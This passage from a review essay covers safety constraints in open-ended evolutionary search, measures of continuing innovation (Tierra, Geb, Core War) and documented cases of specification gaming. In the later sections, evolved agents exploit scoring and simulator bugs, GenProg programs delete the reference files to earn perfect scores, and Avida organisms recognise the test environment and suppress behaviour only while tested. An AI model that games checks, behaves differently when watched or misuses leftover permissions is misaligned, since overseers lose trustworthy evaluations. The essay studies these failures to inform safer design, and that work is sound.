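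The experiment also shows that a designer cannot judge how much a criterion limits innovation by how many agents it rejects. The share of creatures that planted successfully roughly doubled over the runs at all three thresholds. Under the strict threshold, the population changed little even as its success rate rose, because it had found a few reliable ways to pass.

*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) applies the idea to agents and their surroundings together, evolving a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that steer through them. As *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) summarises the rule, a network can reproduce only if it solves at least one maze, and a maze only if at least one network solves it, so impossible mazes leave no descendants. A single run produced many different mazes of increasing complexity and many different routes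 through them, although the algorithm did not measure novelty.

Sheth and colleagues suggest building safety conditions into this method, but they do not work out the details or test it. In the foraging game, with maps evolving alongside the agents, the rules might be:

- An agent may reproduce if it gathers at least 20 berries on at least one map, and no other agent starves on any map where it plays.
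- A map may reproduce if at least one agent that meets both conditions gathers its 20 berries there.

The first rule sets a different standard for each condition. Success on a single map shows that the agent can forage. But if good conduct on one map were also enough, an agent could share there and starve its neighbours everywhere else. The designer would also have to retest the agents whenever new maps appeared, since an agent might have passed only because it had never met a shortage. If maps with abundant berries passed most easily, they might take over, and the agents would never need to learn to share. Requiring some scarcity on every map would prevent this.

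This kind of threshold controls what the next generation inherits. It cannot prevent the first occurrence of the behaviour, because an agent fails the test only after another agent has starved. That may be acceptable in a closed game.

### Keeping a search away from forbidden behaviour

A robot could destroy itself while trying something new, so Ecoffet and colleagues describe a harder problem, selective discovery, in which a search must find desirable behaviours without ever evaluating catastrophic ones. They propose a benchmark based on MAP-Elites, which divides possible behaviours into niches and keeps the best solution found for each. The algorithm would receive lists of wanted and unwanted niches. It would have to choose which solutions to breed from so that it reached high scores in the wanted niches without ever finding a high-scoring solution in an unwanted one. In a simpler version,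 the algorithm would have to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without running any that hit a wall.

A designer usually learns what an agent does by running it, which makes it difficult to reject an agent beforehand. The search needs some way to predict the agent's behaviour, perhaps from its parents or from how closely two niches are related. If the offspring of patch guards often starved their neighbours, for example, the algorithm could breed from guards less often. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed the benchmark without reporting any results.

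Sheth and colleagues propose predicting whether a behaviour is safe from its similarity to behaviours already known to be safe. A search could stay within a set distance ε of those behaviours, so a candidate would need to be both new and close to something familiar. Researchers have developed related methods for ordinary reinforcement learning, including shields that block unsafe actions, but Sheth and colleagues report no experiment extending them to open-ended search. The measure of distance matters because similar behaviours can have different effects. Two foragers might follow nearly identical routes, but one stops a cell short of its neighbour's last berry and the other takes it. As with Scrivens's robot controllers, the search can move outwards only if someone keeps verifying new behaviours and adding them to the safe set.

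Another of their untested proposals is a complexity budget, which limits how much or how fast successive artefacts may change so that people can keep up. This is compatible with open-endedness, because the definition sets no minimum pace. A cap on total complexity, however, could end open-endedness by leaving only a finite number of things to invent. Even with a budget on each step, many small changes can add up to a dangerous one.

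People can also choose the parents. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), six users combined their own choices with automatic novelty search, and each evolved five solutions to each of two deceptive mazes. Ecoffet and colleagues report that human selection made the search more efficient in early experiments of this kind. The experiments measured performance, and Ecoffet and colleagues leave for further study whether human selection also makes the results safer. Because human attention is limited, they suggest training a model of people's preferences to make most of the choices, which would bring back the problem Zhang and colleagues expected with their model of interest.

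### When a forbidden niche is a stepping stone

All of these methods can exclude more than the designer intended. Soros and colleagues imagine a criterion on the early Earth that required more than a single cell could do. It would have discarded the building blocks of later life. The same thing can happen in the foraging game when a designer forbids only harmful behaviour.

Suppose the designer sorts agents into 25 niches by how much of their time they spend guarding a patch and how many berries they leave for others in each game. Agents that guard less than half the time never have more than one berry to spare, so six niches are impossible. Agents that guard at least half the time and leave no more than one berry starve their neighbours, so the designer forbids another six.

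| Berries left for others | 0% of time guarding | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Impossible | Impossible | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted: trade |
| 3 | Impossible | Impossible | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 2 | Impossible | Impossible | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 1 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 0 | Start | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

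The population starts in the bottom left corner, as roamers that share nothing, and a mutation moves an agent one niche up, down, left or right. Without the ban, agents can reach all 19 possible niches. They first learn to guard a patch, which makes them hoarders for a while, and then learn to trade what they have gathered. With the ban, they can reach only four niches. Six are forbidden, and another nine that the designer would have welcomed, including trade, are unreachable because every path to them passes through a forbidden niche. Choosing different parents can't change this.

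Larger mutations could cross the gap by changing guarding and sharing at once. Suppose one offspring in 100 has the right change in guarding and, independently, one in 100 has the right change in sharing. An agent that guards a quarter of the time and leaves one berry would then need about 10,000 offspring to produce one with both changes, compared with about 200 if it could make them one after the other. The ban would therefore slow the search but not stop it. A complexity budget that allowed only one step at a time would also leave the nine niches reachable on its own, but combining it with the ban would make them unreachable.

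The designer could instead let hoarders breed inside the sandbox in a single niche, where they guard half the time and leave one berry, but never release them. That would raise the number of reachable niches from four to 14 and leave five unreachable. Or the designer could change the game, for example by adding a bush that gives roamers berries to spare. That would make the six impossible niches possible and let agents learn to share before they learned to guard. All 19 permitted niches would then be reachable without anyone starving. But both remedies require knowing where the barrier is, and a designer who hopes for surprises will seldom know that.

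### What an eligibility filter costs and prevents

The October 2026 study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues measures both sides of such a filter, although its subjects are programs rather than agents in a game. Language models repeatedly rewrote small programs that had to check for permission before each protected action. Each series of rewrites began with a correct but inefficient program, which the models tried to make more efficient. A typical shortcut was to store a permission and reuse it until its version number changed. After four generations, the researchers added a rule that let someone further up the chain withdraw permission without changing that number. Some programs that had passed every earlier test were unsafe under this rule.

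The researchers separated the decision about which program may run from the decision about which may be the parent of the next version. A simple ban treats these as one decision. For each decision, they either relied on old test results or tested the program again under the new rule. The table shows the state of 72 histories after ten generations. The last column comes from extra tests that combined events in unfamiliar ways.

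| Parent retested | Running program retested | Unsafe | Fully correct | Unsafe in extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| Yes | No | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 72 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 72 | 0 |

Retesting the programs that actually ran removed every unsafe program that the standard tests could detect, even when its parent was unsafe. Retesting only the parents did not help. This supports letting programs that hoard reproduce inside the sandbox but not releasing them.

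Editing unsafe parents still led to more unsafe programs in some cases. Three models edited 42 failed programs for six generations and ended with 14 unsafe programs. When they edited the original correct versions instead, they ended with one. The choice made almost no difference for two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In 48 histories built with parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, selection by old scores also kept 22 unsafe programs in use for up to 100 rounds of editing, although every affected archive contained a correct alternative. An evolving game could have the same problem if agents kept reproducing because of scores they earned before the maps changed. A filter also needs a rule for when nothing passes. If the system rejected every new version and kept the current one, a program already found to be unsafe kept running. Zhang, Wang and colleagues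 recommend returning to an older program that passes the current tests, or pausing if there is none.

An experiment measured how much of the savings full testing gives up by following 288 matched histories for 12 generations. With partial testing for the first three generations and full testing afterwards, the final programs cut running costs by 61% on average, but 65 were unsafe and only 193 were fully correct. With full testing from the start, all 288 were correct and the saving was 43%. Full testing gave up less than 18 percentage points of legitimate savings, because some of the larger saving came from programs that skipped necessary checks or failed to do permitted work. The tests added more to total costs than the programs saved when each version handled only one batch of work, but with 100 batches per version, total costs including the tests still fell by 37%.

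These figures measure how much efficiency is lost to a filter, but not how much novelty. Every program had the same job, the researchers could specify exactly which actions were permitted, and each history began with a correct program to which the system could return. Unlike the foragers on their way to trade, the models therefore never had to pass through a forbidden region to reach a permitted one. To measure the lost novelty, researchers would have to run the same open-ended search with and without the forbidden region and compare which permitted behaviours each run reached.

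## Does innovation in a fixed game come to an end?

Researchers need a way to count inventions, both to compare what two searches invent and to address the dispute over whether innovation in a fixed game ends. Nobody can watch a run forever, but researchers can check whether useful novelties still appear near the end of a long run and whether the population keeps the ones it already has.

### Counting what persists

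In *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, Bedau and Packard (1992) asked how an observer could tell whether a system is evolving at all. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) developed their measure into a test for continuing innovation. The test relies on the idea that a useful innovation lasts. Each component of the population has a counter that goes up by one at every time step while the component exists. The researcher decides beforehand whether a component is a gene, a whole genome or a species.

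Useless components can also last for a while by luck. The researcher therefore needs a shadow run with the same births and deaths, but parents and victims picked at random. Channon recommends a stricter version of the test in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, where the shadow restarts from the real population after every snapshot. A component gains a point when it survives only in the game and loses one when it survives only in the shadow.

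Suppose agents in the foraging game carry genes for roaming, guarding and baiting, and the researcher takes five snapshots.

| Gene | Snapshots in the game | Snapshots in the shadow | Raw activity | Adjusted activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roaming | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Guarding | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Baiting | 5 | None | 1 | 1 |

At the fifth snapshot three genes are present, so the diversity is 3. Total raw activity is 9, and total adjusted activity is 4. The researcher uses the most negative score of any gene during the run to estimate how large a score chance could produce. If that was −1, only scores above 1 count as signs of adaptation. Guarding's score first exceeds 1 at the fifth snapshot, so guarding is the one new adaptation. Dividing its score of 2 by the number of genes gives a "new activity" of 2/3.

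Bedau and colleagues sort evolving systems into three classes. In class 1, the system shows no activity beyond what the shadow also shows. In class 2, new adaptations keep arriving, but total activity levels off because the population loses old ones about as fast. In class 3, new adaptations keep arriving and total activity keeps growing. Their definition of unbounded growth is strict, requiring the highest value so far to rise at least in proportion to time.

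Bedau and colleagues applied the test to Echo, a model by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate, and it never reached class 3. When almost every child mutated, the population was full of different genomes but adapted no more than its shadow. At moderate mutation rates, with frequent interaction, Echo reached class 2. The fossil record since the Cambrian period reached class 3, in data covering 7,111 families of organisms. But the fossils had no shadow for comparison. Bedau and colleagues assumed that a family had to be well adapted to leave fossils at all, and they acknowledge that recent periods have left more fossils to find.

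Other artificial worlds did no better than Echo. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues had already compared the fossil record with Evita, a program similar to Tierra, and Bugs, whose agents live on a grid, in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (1997). Diversity and total activity rose strongly in the fossils but not in either program, according to the summary in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026). *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Tierra also fell short of the unbounded class.

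The test can miss an invention that creates a new kind of component. For example, a count of genes would not include the first trade between foragers. Bedau and colleagues reply that a major invention usually leaves traces at lower levels, just as the origin of multicellular life would show up in a count of cell types. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) defends the test as the best one available, but notes that it does not distinguish innovations that build on earlier ones from those that do not.

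### Longer creatures in Tierra

Another way to look for continuing innovation is to measure whether organisms become more complex. Length is a poor guide, because a long program may be mostly padding. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, therefore measured how much of a Tierra creature's code affects its behaviour. If ω is the number of programs of length ℓ that behave exactly as the creature does, its complexity in instructions is

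C = ℓ − log₃₂ ω,

where 32 is the number of instructions in Tierra's language. Suppose a creature has 80 instructions, and 20 of them could be anything without changing what it does. Then ω is 32²⁰ and the complexity is 80 − 20 = 60. A creature made entirely of padding would have a complexity of zero, however long it was.

Standish decided whether two creatures behaved identically by pitting each against the others from the same run, which left 26 distinct types. He then estimated ω for each type by following chains of harmless mutations and by random sampling, which took nearly eight years of processor time spread over many machines.

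In the run Standish analysed, Tierra gave each creature processor time in proportion to its length, so that long creatures were at no disadvantage. Creatures grew from 80 instructions to 526 within the first 1.4 billion executed instructions, but their complexity showed no sign of rising over the full six billion. The most complex type he lists is the 80-instruction ancestor, with a complexity of about 70. A 397-instruction type that appeared more than three billion instructions into the run had a complexity of only 34.

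In Tierra, giving every creature equal processor time, as Ray did in his earliest experiments, favours short programs, while giving time in proportion to length lets padding accumulate. Standish looked for a setting between the two in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*. In runs of ten billion instructions, a slight disadvantage for long creatures produced the highest complexity. In the best run, one creature reached nearly twice the ancestor's complexity within the first 50 million instructions. Another creature more complex than the ancestor appeared after 4.1 billion instructions, and only simple types emerged after that.

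That run drew its random numbers from physical events inside the computer. Standish thought that numbers generated by a formula might limit complexity, but the difference between the two sources was probably not statistically significant.

These results are strong evidence that Tierra's creatures did not keep growing more complex, but weaker evidence that innovation stopped, because a new parasite can be simpler than its host. Standish suggests that researchers may have been measuring the wrong thing. Individual organisms on Earth changed little in complexity for about two billion years, and since the Cambrian the clearest growth has been in the network of relations between species. A measure of individual creatures would miss much of that growth.

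### Geb

Geb is the main evidence on the other side. Alastair Channon's world is a 20 by 20 grid whose edges join up, with at most one agent per square. There is no food and no fitness function. An agent can turn left or right, move forward, kill the agent in front of it or reproduce with that agent. A neural network chooses among these actions based on signals from the networks of nearby agents. Each agent's genome, a string of binary digits, contains rules for growing its network. Every birth and death results from what agents do to one another, so selection changes whenever the population does.

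Every run starts with agents whose genome is a single digit. The first species to dominate always turns in circles while trying to kill and reproduce, and its members keep one another moving with their signals. In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon describes "rebels" that pick up these signals, turn to face the circling agents and attack them. This is an autocurriculum like the one in hide-and-seek, except that the agents reproduce instead of being trained.

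Channon counted the genes that agents actually used in growing their networks. In a typical run of six million time steps, with more than 580 million births, new adaptations kept arriving and total activity kept growing. Geb had passed the 1998 test, and Channon responded by looking for faults in the test. He found two:

- The shadow drifts away from the real population over a long run until it is no longer a fair comparison. This is why he began resetting it after each snapshot.
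- If diversity has a ceiling, a single gene that survives forever is enough to make the mean activity grow without limit. He therefore required the median to grow as well.

Geb passed the stricter test too. In 20 new runs, 15 showed continuing growth, three effectively died out, and two stalled when the only surviving species stopped reproducing. Channon blames the failures on the small population, which has room for only one or two species at a time. Two other researchers, Stout and Spector, had tried to get systems that were plainly not lifelike to pass the test, and failed.

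Geb therefore counts against the claim that innovation in a fixed world must soon end. But Channon could explain the agents' behaviour only in the early stages, because later networks were too tangled to interpret. The statistics show that new genes kept proving useful, but not what they were useful for. It is therefore unclear whether Geb remains learnable for a human observer, as the definition by Hughes and colleagues requires. Calling Geb's evolution "unbounded" is also an extrapolation, since the curves were still rising when the runs stopped.

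Few systems have repeated the result, and in 2024 Channon knew of no other self-contained program that had passed the stricter test. De Pinho and Sinapayen then applied the test to the Tree of Life Simulation, in which agents on a 50-by-50 grid eat one another and clone themselves. They ran the simulation 20 times for two million steps each. Raw total activity appeared to keep growing in eight runs, levelled off in four and was unclear in the other eight. After they adjusted for the shadow, no run passed, and new activity was almost always zero. They judged the curves by eye, and think the result might change if they counted individuals or species instead of genes.

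### What a bigger world buys

Channon also varied the size of Geb's world, which comes closer than any other experiment here to comparing a fixed world with an expanding one. *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* measures an agent's complexity as the number of different genes that help to grow its network. Channon varied the grid's side from 10 to 80 squares and the maximum number of neurons per agent from 20 to 160, with 20 runs for each combination.

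When Channon raised only the grid size or only the number of neurons allowed per agent, the complexity of the most complex agents approached a ceiling. It kept rising when he raised both limits together, but only logarithmically, with each doubling of both adding fewer than two genes. He later calculated the result for a grid 80 million squares on a side, which could hold 6.4 quadrillion agents, with up to 160 million neurons each. The most complex agents would still use only about 53 genes, compared with about 20,000 protein-coding genes in a nematode worm.

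So a fixed Geb can keep producing useful new genes while the complexity of its agents stays near a ceiling set by the size of the world. This may explain some of the disagreement about fixed games, since a researcher who counts adaptations will see no end to them even if agents never become as intricate as animals. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that most artificial evolutionary systems reach plateaus of complexity. Enlarging the world raises the ceiling, but in Geb it does so far too slowly to be a practical way to evolve complex agents.

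### Core War and the Digital Red Queen

A language model can propose changes that random mutation would take far too long to find, so it might help a population get past such a plateau. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs called warriors, which share a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells. Each cell holds one instruction, and the warriors take turns executing one instruction at a time. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its own code. It wins by making its opponents execute an invalid instruction, which stops them. Human players have written warriors that scatter invalid instructions through the memory, copy themselves to many places, or search for the enemy before attacking.

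The experiment's name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay where she is. It works as follows:

1. The run starts with one warrior, usually a human-written one.
2. The program picks a warrior from an archive and asks a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to improve it. The model gets a short manual for the game's language but no results from battles.
3. The new warrior fights all the earlier champions at once. At every moment the surviving warriors share a fixed number of points, so a warrior does best by outliving the others.
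4. The archive uses MAP-Elites to keep the best warrior in each niche. The niches depend on how many parallel threads a warrior starts and how much memory it uses.
5. After many repetitions, the best warrior becomes the next champion, and a new round begins with one more opponent.

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 steps of evolution per opponent. They then started 96 multi-round runs from different human-written warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. They averaged results over 1,920 archives, which would mean 20 rounds per run if each round filled one archive.

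| Warriors | Result against human-written warriors |
|---|---|
| One written by the model without evolution | Beats 1.7% on average |
| Best of eight written without evolution | Together beat 22.1% |
| 294 specialists, each evolved against one opponent | Together beat 89.1%, or 96.3% with ties |
| One such specialist | Beats or ties with 27.9% on average |
| A strong warrior evolved by the Digital Red Queen | Beats 80.1%, or 84.5% with ties |

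A specialist usually beat the warrior it had evolved against but few others. Over successive rounds, champions got better at beating warriors they had never faced. Rock-paper-scissors cycles also became rarer. When each new warrior had to face the last ten champions instead of only the latest, there were 77% fewer cycles.

At the same time, Kumar and colleagues found that champions from separate runs behaved more alike from round to round, as measured by their scores against the human-written warriors. Within each run, behaviour also changed more and more slowly. The code remained as varied as before. *Digital Red Queen*, Sakana AI's summary of its own work, compares this to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately.

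### Why the warriors grew alike

The results do not show that the runs converged because Core War has little left to discover, which would be evidence that innovation in a fixed game ends. Champions were still changing, and the curve that Kumar and colleagues fitted implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The convergence was so weak that it showed only in statistics over many runs. Part of the slowdown also comes from the method, because each new round changes the problem less. The latest champion makes up half of the opposition in round 2 but only a twentieth in round 20.

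The measure of behaviour may also make good warriors look more alike than they are, because it records how well a warrior does against each opponent but not how it fights. Two unrelated warriors that each beat a random half of the opponents will get different results against about 50% of them. If each beats a random 90%, their results will differ against only about 18%. Two very good warriors can therefore have similar profiles even if one floods the memory with copies of itself and the other hunts down its enemies.

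A strong general strategy is a better explanation. In the archives, warriors with many threads did best, and an opponent has to stop every thread to win. The method also favours generalists, because each champion has to do well against all its predecessors at once. Such a strategy reduces the variety of champions without exhausting the game's possible strategies. This can happen in any self-play.

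The language model may also have biased all the runs in the same direction, since Kumar and colleagues used one model with the same instructions throughout. Each round built on earlier champions, so small biases could accumulate over thousands of edits and make the runs converge. Without this accumulation, a fixed bias would affect the first round as much as the last and would not make the runs converge. The lasting variety in the code counts somewhat against this explanation, though a model could produce the same tactic in many different programs. Larger models did not perform much better in preliminary tests, but those tests measured strength, not variety. Repeating the runs with unrelated models, and with random mutation as far as that is feasible, would show how much of the convergence is due to the game.

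Core War also shows that a game's theoretical richness doesn't guarantee continued innovation. Kumar and colleagues call the game Turing-complete, meaning that with enough memory it could run any computation. The champions' behaviour was still converging, because selection kept favouring the same kind of success.

### Worlds that change with their agents

If selection in a fixed world keeps rewarding the same solution, one remedy is to keep changing the problem. POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, 2019) does this with two-legged walkers and obstacle courses of gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. The courses mutate as the walkers learn, and POET keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tries walkers on one another's courses, since a gait learned on steps may also work on stumps. Some of the resulting courses were too hard for walkers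 trained on them directly.

POET shows that a changing world can lead agents to skills they would not reach in a fixed one. But its world is limited, because a few numbers, such as gap width and stump height, define every course. Enhanced POET, a 2020 successor, used small neural networks to generate the terrain. It kept producing and solving new courses after the original had slowed down, which suggests that the original's way of describing courses had limited it.

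Newer generators can produce a far wider range of environments. OMNI-EPIC (2024), a successor to OMNI, has a language model write new environments as computer code. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a text description into a world that a user can move through. At launch, its worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes, and DeepMind listed interaction between several independent agents as an unsolved problem. Genie 3 therefore could not yet replace the simulator in an experiment like hide-and-seek. The StarCraft system of 2026 varies the agents' tasks but leaves the rules of the game unchanged.

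In the foraging game, a POET-like generator might vary the size of the grid and how fast berries grow, but it would never add a lake because it has no setting for water. A generator that writes code could add a lake, and the agents might then need boats. This is a gain that competition in the original game could not have produced.

Yet if the generator never changes, it and the game form a larger fixed system, so the finite-state argument and the more practical worry about repetition still apply. A language model with fixed training may start to produce variations on lakes, just as the original POET could only produce variations on gaps and stumps. The limit on innovation now lies in the generator. It may be so remote that no experiment would reach it, but that has to be measured, because a generator's large range doesn't guarantee continued innovation any more than a game's large number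 of states does.

How a world changes may matter as much as how often. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) studies cellular automata, grids of cells that update according to a rule, and varies that rule over time in three ways. Rules that changed in response to the state of the system produced open-ended behaviour most often, and only they continued to do so as the system grew. POET works on a similar principle when it chooses courses to suit its walkers. But the cellular automata contained no agents, and the experiment tested whether patterns repeated or differed from those of an isolated system, not whether anything became better adapted.

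### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The studies so far differ in their worlds, agents and measures, so nobody can tell which of these explains their different results. A better experiment would take one population late in a long run, copy it many times and run groups of copies under different conditions. One group would stay in the same world. Another would get a larger world of the same kind, as in Geb. For other groups, a fixed generator would add new kinds of objects, either at random or in response to what the agents had learned. A last group would have a generator that also received new information from people. All groups would use the same amount of computation.

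If useful novelty stopped in the unchanged world but continued with a fixed generator, the original game would have been the obstacle. If it also stopped with the fixed generator and continued only with outside information, that would be the strongest evidence so far for those who doubt that closed systems can keep innovating. If it continued in every group, that would support those who think competition can sustain innovation. Comparing random with responsive changes would show whether the agents need new problems suited to them or just more variety.

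Researchers would also have to agree on what to measure. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) finds that there is still no full consensus on a definition of open-ended evolution. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) argues that truly open-ended behaviour will outgrow any measure chosen in advance. This is a good reason to use several measures and add to them during a run. Without any measures, a plateau could be mistaken for a kind of novelty that nobody had thought to count. Adjusted activity would show whether new components were useful, a complexity measure would detect padding, and an observer frozen at the moment of copying would test for surprise. Channon also wants worlds in which people can see what the agents are doing and check the statistics against it.

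Deciding how long the runs should last is harder. Both Tierra and hide-and-seek went through long quiet periods before something new appeared, and anyone who had stopped a run during one of them would have concluded that innovation was over. A rising curve does not show that innovation will continue either, since it may level off soon after the experiment ends. Researchers could at least fix the length in advance, for example at ten times the longest pause seen so far, and report how long innovation lasted instead of declaring it endless or exhausted.

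## Which constraints do agents break, and do repairs stop innovation?

The longer a population produces new behaviour, the more chances it has to find a gap in its game. Some gaps let an agent spoil an experiment's score and others let it delete files, so it matters which of the four layers failed: the score, the intended rules, the game program or the host computer. Most documented cases come from the 32 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues gathered from the researchers involved.

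### Exploits of the score and the intended rules

In 1994 Karl Sims published work in which he evolved the bodies and control systems of block creatures together in a simulated physical world. On land, a creature's fitness was its average speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures grew tall and stiff and fell over. A tall body has potential energy, which turns into speed as it falls. When a rigid 20-metre pole topples, its centre moves 10 metres sideways, which averages one metre per second over the test. Some creatures added a somersault and travelled further. All the creatures obeyed the simulated physics, and the program measured their speed correctly. The flaw was in the score, which rewarded any horizontal movement, including a fall.

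Experts often leave requirements out of a score when they seem too obvious to mention. An evolved optical design did twice as well as designs that an earlier search had picked as probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

An experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune had a gap in its intended rules. They wanted neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which foods were poisonous, so they changed the poisonous items every generation. But the best networks ignored nearly all their inputs. The program always alternated food and poison, and although nobody had meant the order to carry information, a network only had to do the opposite of what had been right the last time.

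Something similar happened with GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty software by evolving it. Its users limited each program's processor time to stop endless computations. Some evolved programs then slept forever, which uses no processor time. Box surfing in hide-and-seek belongs at this layer too.

### Exploits of the game program

In other cases the written rules were sound, but the program failed to carry them out. The distinction is slight, because none of these agents wrote to memory it should not have reached, unlike the forager that put a berry in column 10. But the repair was to fix the software rather than change the rules.

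Sims's swimming creatures exploited errors in how his simulator calculated motion. The simulator advanced time in small steps and at first used the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. The resulting errors are small for slow movements but build up for fast ones. For example, a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring should always have the same total energy. With steps of a thousandth of a second, the Euler method increases that energy by about 4% every second if the weight bounces once a second, and about fiftyfold every second if it bounces ten times a second. Creatures that twitched small body parts very quickly gained energy in a similar way and swam at impossible speeds.

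Creatures selected for jumping found a different fault. If one knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the collision code threw it into the air. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes a video of outtakes of creatures cheating in unexpected ways.

In NERO, a game released in 2005, players train robots that evolve while the game runs. A player puts up walls so that the robots will learn to go around them. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls because of a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial software the team used to build the game.

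Robert Feldt's simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier had a fault closer to the one in column 10. He was evolving software to control the brakes, which had to stop an aircraft quickly without straining it. The simulation stored forces in a limited amount of memory, and a number too large to fit rolled over to zero, as a three-digit counter goes from 999 to 000. Some controllers produced a force so large that the simulation recorded it as zero, treated the landing as perfectly gentle and gave it a perfect score.

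### Two tricks in Q\*bert

In the Atari game Q\*bert, enemies chase a character around a pyramid of platforms, and the character must visit every platform to finish a level. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) evolved a neural network to play the game from the screen image. In each generation, the algorithm made 798 variants of the network by adding random noise to its 1.7 million parameters. Each variant played one game, and the algorithm then moved the network towards a weighted average of the 50 that scored best.

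One evolved player stopped trying to finish the first level and baited an enemy instead. It jumped off the platforms whenever the enemy was right beside it, the enemy followed, and the player scored points for the kill. It could repeat this for as long as the game lasted. Published accounts disagree about why this worked. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, who first reported the behavior, write that the player loses a life with each jump but earns enough points to win one back. Lehman and colleagues attribute it to a known bug that stops the game from counting the lost life. If the first account is right, the program worked as written and the player exploited the scoring rules.

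The other trick certainly involved a bug. After the player completed the first level with a particular sequence of moves, the game did not advance to the second. Instead, the platforms began to blink, and the player collected points by hopping about seemingly at random. This raised the best score by a computer player from about 24,000 to nearly a million, although the game's counter resets to zero after 99,999. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why the game did this. The original developers, who had written a different version, did not know about the bug.

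The network could not trigger the bug reliably. It scored low in 22 of 30 test games, each of which began with up to 30 idle steps. Its average score was about 263,000, which is consistent with the other eight games scoring near a million. Two other training runs with the same algorithm averaged about 16,700 and 5,100. A tester who watched the first network play one game would have had a 73% chance of missing the exploit, and one who watched ten games would still have had about a 4% chance.

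### Effects outside the game

In 1997 students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. Networks that opened with such a move won many games because their opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. If an opponent used one byte for every square, a board a million squares on each side would need a trillion bytes, far more than a student's computer had in 1997. The evolved player caused these crashes just by submitting moves, without accessing its opponents' memory.

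GenProg affected its host more directly. In one set of experiments, a program's fitness depended on how closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the files, and with no correct output to compare against, the scoring code gave every program full marks.

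Deleting the files helped every candidate equally, so selection did not favour the deletion itself. A random change in one program was enough to make the whole population's scores meaningless. A forager would have to break out of its game to reach a file, but GenProg's candidates ran directly on the machine with permission to delete files. Without that permission, no candidate could have deleted them, however novel the programs became.

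| Exploit | What the agent could affect | What it could not affect |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling creatures | Their own height and how they fell | The physics and the scoring formula |
| Sims's twitching swimmers | Their own speed, through errors in the calculation | The code that did the calculation |
| NERO's wall-walkers | Their own position in the game | The walls and the game's code |
| The blinking platforms in Q\*bert | The progress of the level and the score | The game's code and the computer running it |
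| The distant tic-tac-toe move | How much memory opponents tried to use | Opponents' code and files |
| The deleted target files | Files on the host, and every rival's score | Anything it had no permission to change |

In one of the two cases that reached beyond the game, the agent made a move that other programs handled badly. In the other, the agent used a permission that nobody had removed. Neither agent had to be cleverer than Sims's swimmers to do this.

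### Three repairs in Avida

Charles Ofria had to repair the same Avida experiment three times. He began the Avida platform with two colleagues in 1993. As in Tierra, self-copying programs compete to reproduce, but each Avida program normally has its own protected memory. Programs that perform certain logical tasks earn extra processor speed, so they copy themselves sooner. Ofria wanted to study how programs adapt to high mutation rates by becoming less vulnerable to mutations. To isolate that effect, he tried to stop them from evolving to replicate faster.

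1. **A fixed test.** Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level at first but later began to climb. The test always used the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that recognised them and stopped replicating. They then resumed in the real environment.
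2. **A randomised test.** Ofria gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the real environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Organisms now performed the tasks that sped them up only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test, and could then profit from it afterwards.
3. **Tracking lineages.** Ofria finally followed replication rates along each line of descent and eliminated, during the run itself, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. This worked.

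The test removed the fast replicators it could detect and left those it missed to multiply, so none of this required the organisms to plan.

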